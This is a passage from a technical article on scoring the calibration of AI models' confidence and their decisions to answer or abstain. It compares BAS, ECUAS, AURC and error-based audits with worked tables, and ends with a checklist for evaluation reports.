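BAS is the average of these scores over all questions. A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.60 scores 0.60 + ln 0.40 = −0.32. One at 0.99 scores 0.99 + ln 0.01 = −3.62, which lowers the average about as much as eleven wrong answers at 0.60.

If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the agent states a confidence of *s*, the expected score is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*), which is highest when *s* = *p*. An agent that is right 80% of the time averages 0.48 if it says 80%, but 0.07 if it says 99%.

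The table shows three scores for the 20 answers from the opening example. The first row uses the original confidences. The second uses a confidence of 0.65 for every answer, and the third keeps the two groups but uses each group's true accuracy as its confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Risk at 60% coverage | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.17 | 25% | 0.24 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 35% (12 answers picked at random) | 0.28 |
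| 0.75 and 0.50 | 0 | 25% | 0.30 |

ECE is the same for the last two rows, and the risk is the same for the first and last. BAS distinguishes all three, and it ranks the uninformative constant above the original confidences because it heavily penalizes the three wrong answers at 0.90.

### Twelve models compared

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, most of them well behind today's best, on three sets of questions. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, every model scored below 0, so a user would have done better to ignore the models than to trust their confidence. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, every model scored between 0.39 and 0.76. On 60 competition maths problems from AIME, scores ranged from −6.52 for Phi-4 to 0.57 for GPT-oss-120b. More accurate models usually scored higher, but GPT-4o solved 11.7% of the AIME problems and scored −5.06, while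 the smallest Mistral model solved only 5.0% and scored −1.68.

Two models on SimpleQA were almost identical on every measure except BAS:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | 0.75 | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | 0.74 | −1.26 |

Llama gave more of its wrong answers at a confidence close to 100%. The difference in BAS is far larger than the margins of error (0.24 and 0.12). On AIME the two models also had similar ECEs (0.528 and 0.548) and very different BAS values (−3.81 and −1.42), but there Llama's ranking was worse too.

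The size of such differences depends partly on where the evaluator caps confidence. A wrong answer at 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues lower every confidence above 0.9999 to that value, which limits the loss to 8.21 points. A cap of 0.99 would limit it to 3.62. Models often report 100% confidence, so a BAS is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the cap.

Wu and colleagues improved Llama's score to −0.25 by asking it for three candidate answers with probabilities and keeping the most likely one. Using separate questions to correct its original confidences raised the score to 0.024. This correction removed the overconfidence, but the corrected confidences contained almost no information about which answers were right. A model that stated its overall accuracy of 19.4% for every answer would score 0.020.

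BAS also spreads its thresholds evenly between 0 and 1, so half of them correspond to penalties below 1 and only a tenth to penalties above 9. Someone who runs a medical service can give the high thresholds more weight, and a model still scores best by reporting its honest confidence. With one such weighting, GPT-4o's score on AIME fell from −5.06 to −13.61.

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, had already averaged the same points over the same range of thresholds, for agents that decide whether to run a tool call. They also report results at individual penalties, which are easier to act on. When the agent used Llama 3.2 3B's raw confidence to decide which calls to run, it earned 0.231 points per call at a penalty of 1/9 but lost 1.528 at a penalty of 9. An agent that never ran a call would have scored 0 at both penalties.

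### ECUAS and its adjustable weight

Estienne and colleagues' ECUAS (expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems), from May 2026, works with costs, so lower is better. A wrong answer costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and rejecting an answer costs an amount γ that varies between users. ECUAS averages the cost over all values of γ, and a setting *n* determines how much weight each value gets. For questions with many possible answers, the cost of one answer is

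$$C_0 = (1-s) - w\ln(1-s)$$

$$C_n = (1-s)^{n+1} + w\,\frac{n+1}{n}\bigl(1-(1-s)^n\bigr) \quad \text{for } n>0$$

where *w* is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The table shows the effect of *n*.

| Answer | *n* = 0 | *n* = 1 | *n* = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Right, confidence 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.60 | 1.32 | 1.36 | 1.01 |
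| Wrong, confidence 0.99 | 4.62 | 1.98 | 1.01 |

At *n* = 128, ECUAS nearly equals the error rate, and confidence hardly affects it. At *n* = 1, it equals the Brier score plus the error rate. At *n* = 0, which Estienne and colleagues recommend where a wrong answer could do serious harm, it equals 1 − BAS, so reporting both scores adds no information.

Estienne and colleagues object that AURC never penalizes confidence that is too high or too low, as long as the ranking of answers stays the same. They measured Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's confidence on trivia questions in two ways, by taking the probability the model assigned to its answer's text and by asking the model for a number. AURC was 0.025 for the first and 0.024 for the second. At *n* = 0, ECUAS was 0.272 for the first and 0.462 for the second, because the stated numbers were less well calibrated and worse at separating right answers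 from wrong ones.

The objection matters if users read the confidence as a probability. Estienne and colleagues concede that their measure may not suit someone who plans to find a good threshold by trial and error. For that person, it does no harm that AURC is unaffected by the scale of the confidence scores.

They also warn against comparing ECE or AUROC between systems that give different answers. These measures test how well confidence predicts a system's own mistakes, so each system is in effect tested on different mistakes. BAS and ECUAS avoid this problem because they score the answer and the confidence together.

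All these scores depend on correct marking, and the logarithmic ones are especially sensitive to errors in it. Estienne and colleagues had people re-mark answers to 455 trivia questions that a language model had already marked. For Gemini 2.5 Pro stating its confidence as a number, the re-marking lowered the measured error rate from 7.3% to 3.7%, a difference of about 16 answers. It also lowered the ECUAS at *n* = 0 from 0.465 to 0.185, which moved this method of getting a confidence from second to first among the three tested. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of their model's markings by hand and found no disagreement, so the problem varies with the questions and the judge.

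### Scores that grade a threshold

Risk-coverage curves, BAS and ECUAS all measure how well an agent would do if someone applied a threshold to its stated confidence. None of them uses the agent's own decision to answer or hold back.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode scored much worse when it decided for itself whether to answer than when software applied the right threshold to its stated confidence. At penalties of 10 or more, the averages were −0.610 and −0.033, with points scaled by the size of the penalty. A developer who planned to let the model decide would learn little about how it would perform from a score that describes its results with the software threshold.

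These scores are useful if the deployed system applies a threshold. If the agent decides for itself when to answer, the evaluator has to count its decisions.

### An audit of 1,000 decisions

Suppose an evaluator gives two agents the same 1,000 questions with the same search results and records whether each agent answers or holds back. The evidence is good for 600 questions and not good for the other 400. Agent A answers 580 of the 600 and 200 of the 400. Agent B answers 390 of the 600 and 10 of the 400.

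With one decision per question, CE is the share of wrong decisions. Agent A answered prematurely 200 times and wrongly withheld an answer 20 times. Agent B answered prematurely 10 times and wrongly withheld an answer 210 times. Each made 220 wrong decisions, so both have a CE of 0.22.

The evaluator then weights the two kinds of mistake. In the first setting, a premature answer counts five times as much as a withheld one, so Agent A's total is 200 × 5 + 20 = 1,020 and Agent B's is 10 × 5 + 210 = 260. The second setting reverses the weights. The table includes two fixed strategies for comparison.

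| Strategy | Premature | Withheld | CE | Total if premature answers cost 5 | Total if withheld answers cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 200 | 20 | 0.22 | 1,020 | 300 |
| Agent B | 10 | 210 | 0.22 | 260 | 1,060 |
| Never answer | 0 | 600 | 0.60 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Always answer | 400 | 0 | 0.40 | 2,000 | 400 |

Agent B is the better choice when a premature answer does more harm than a withheld one, and Agent A is better when it does less. In the first case, Agent A also does worse than an agent that never answers. In the second, Agent B does worse than one that always answers. CE doesn't show this, because both agents score better on it than either fixed strategy. Youden's J is 0.47 for Agent A and 0.63 for Agent B, so it would rank Agent B higher regardless of how harmful each error is.

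To relate how bad premature and withheld answers are to the penalty for a wrong answer, the evaluator needs to know how often answers are right. Suppose both agents are right 90% of the time with good evidence and 20% without it. A premature answer is then five times as bad as a withheld one at a penalty of about 3.6, and a fifth as bad at a penalty of about 0.46. Agent A gets 562 of its 780 answers right (72%), and Agent B gets 353 of its 400 (88%). A reader would pick Agent B from the percentages alone but Agent A from the number of right answers alone.

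A score based on confidence might not distinguish the agents at all. If both had drafted the same answers with the same confidences for all 1,000 questions and differed only in which of those answers they gave, their AURC, BAS and ECUAS would be identical.

### What to put in the report

A sound report lets readers redo this calculation with their own costs. It should contain the following, in this order:

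1. **Reference policy and costs.** State when the agent should have answered, what each kind of mistake costs, and whether the prompt told the agent. Fix these before the test, along with the comparisons you plan to make. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) names five comparisons on one set of trivia questions that its researchers had specified before they ran the test.

2. **Labels and their agreement.** Say who or what labelled the evidence, what information the judge had, and how well it agreed with people on the evidence label itself. Measure agreement on traces that played no part in writing the instructions. Shao and colleagues dropped or merged the kinds of label on which their experts agreed poorly, going from 12 to 8, and used the same 190 traces over three rounds, so their published agreement may be somewhat flattering. Small error rates need the most care here.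 Agent B's 10 premature answers are 2.5% of the answers it gave, so a judge that mistakes good evidence for poor 2.5% of the time could have produced all of them.

3. **The two error rates, with denominators.** Agent A answered prematurely on 200 of 400 questions (50%) and withheld an answer on 20 of 600 (3.3%). For Agent B the figures are 10 of 400 (2.5%) and 210 of 600 (35%). If runs have several turns, add the number of turns by which supported answers came late.

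4. **Fixed-strategy scores.** Give the results of never answering and always answering on the same questions and at the same costs. For agents that search, add a fixed limit on the number of searches.

5. **Subgroups.** Repeat both error rates for groups chosen in advance, with the number of questions in each.

6. **Intervals.** Agent A's rate of premature answers has a 95% margin of about 5 percentage points, and Agent B's has one of about 1.5. The margin on each CE is about 0.026. For the difference between two agents, resample whole questions.

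7. **Accuracy of the answers given.** Report it together with the share of questions answered, and separately for answers with and without good evidence. An agent that never answers has no accuracy to report, so leave the entry blank instead of writing 0% or 100%. If you add BAS or ECUAS, state how you obtained the confidence, the highest value you allowed and, for ECUAS, the value of *n*.
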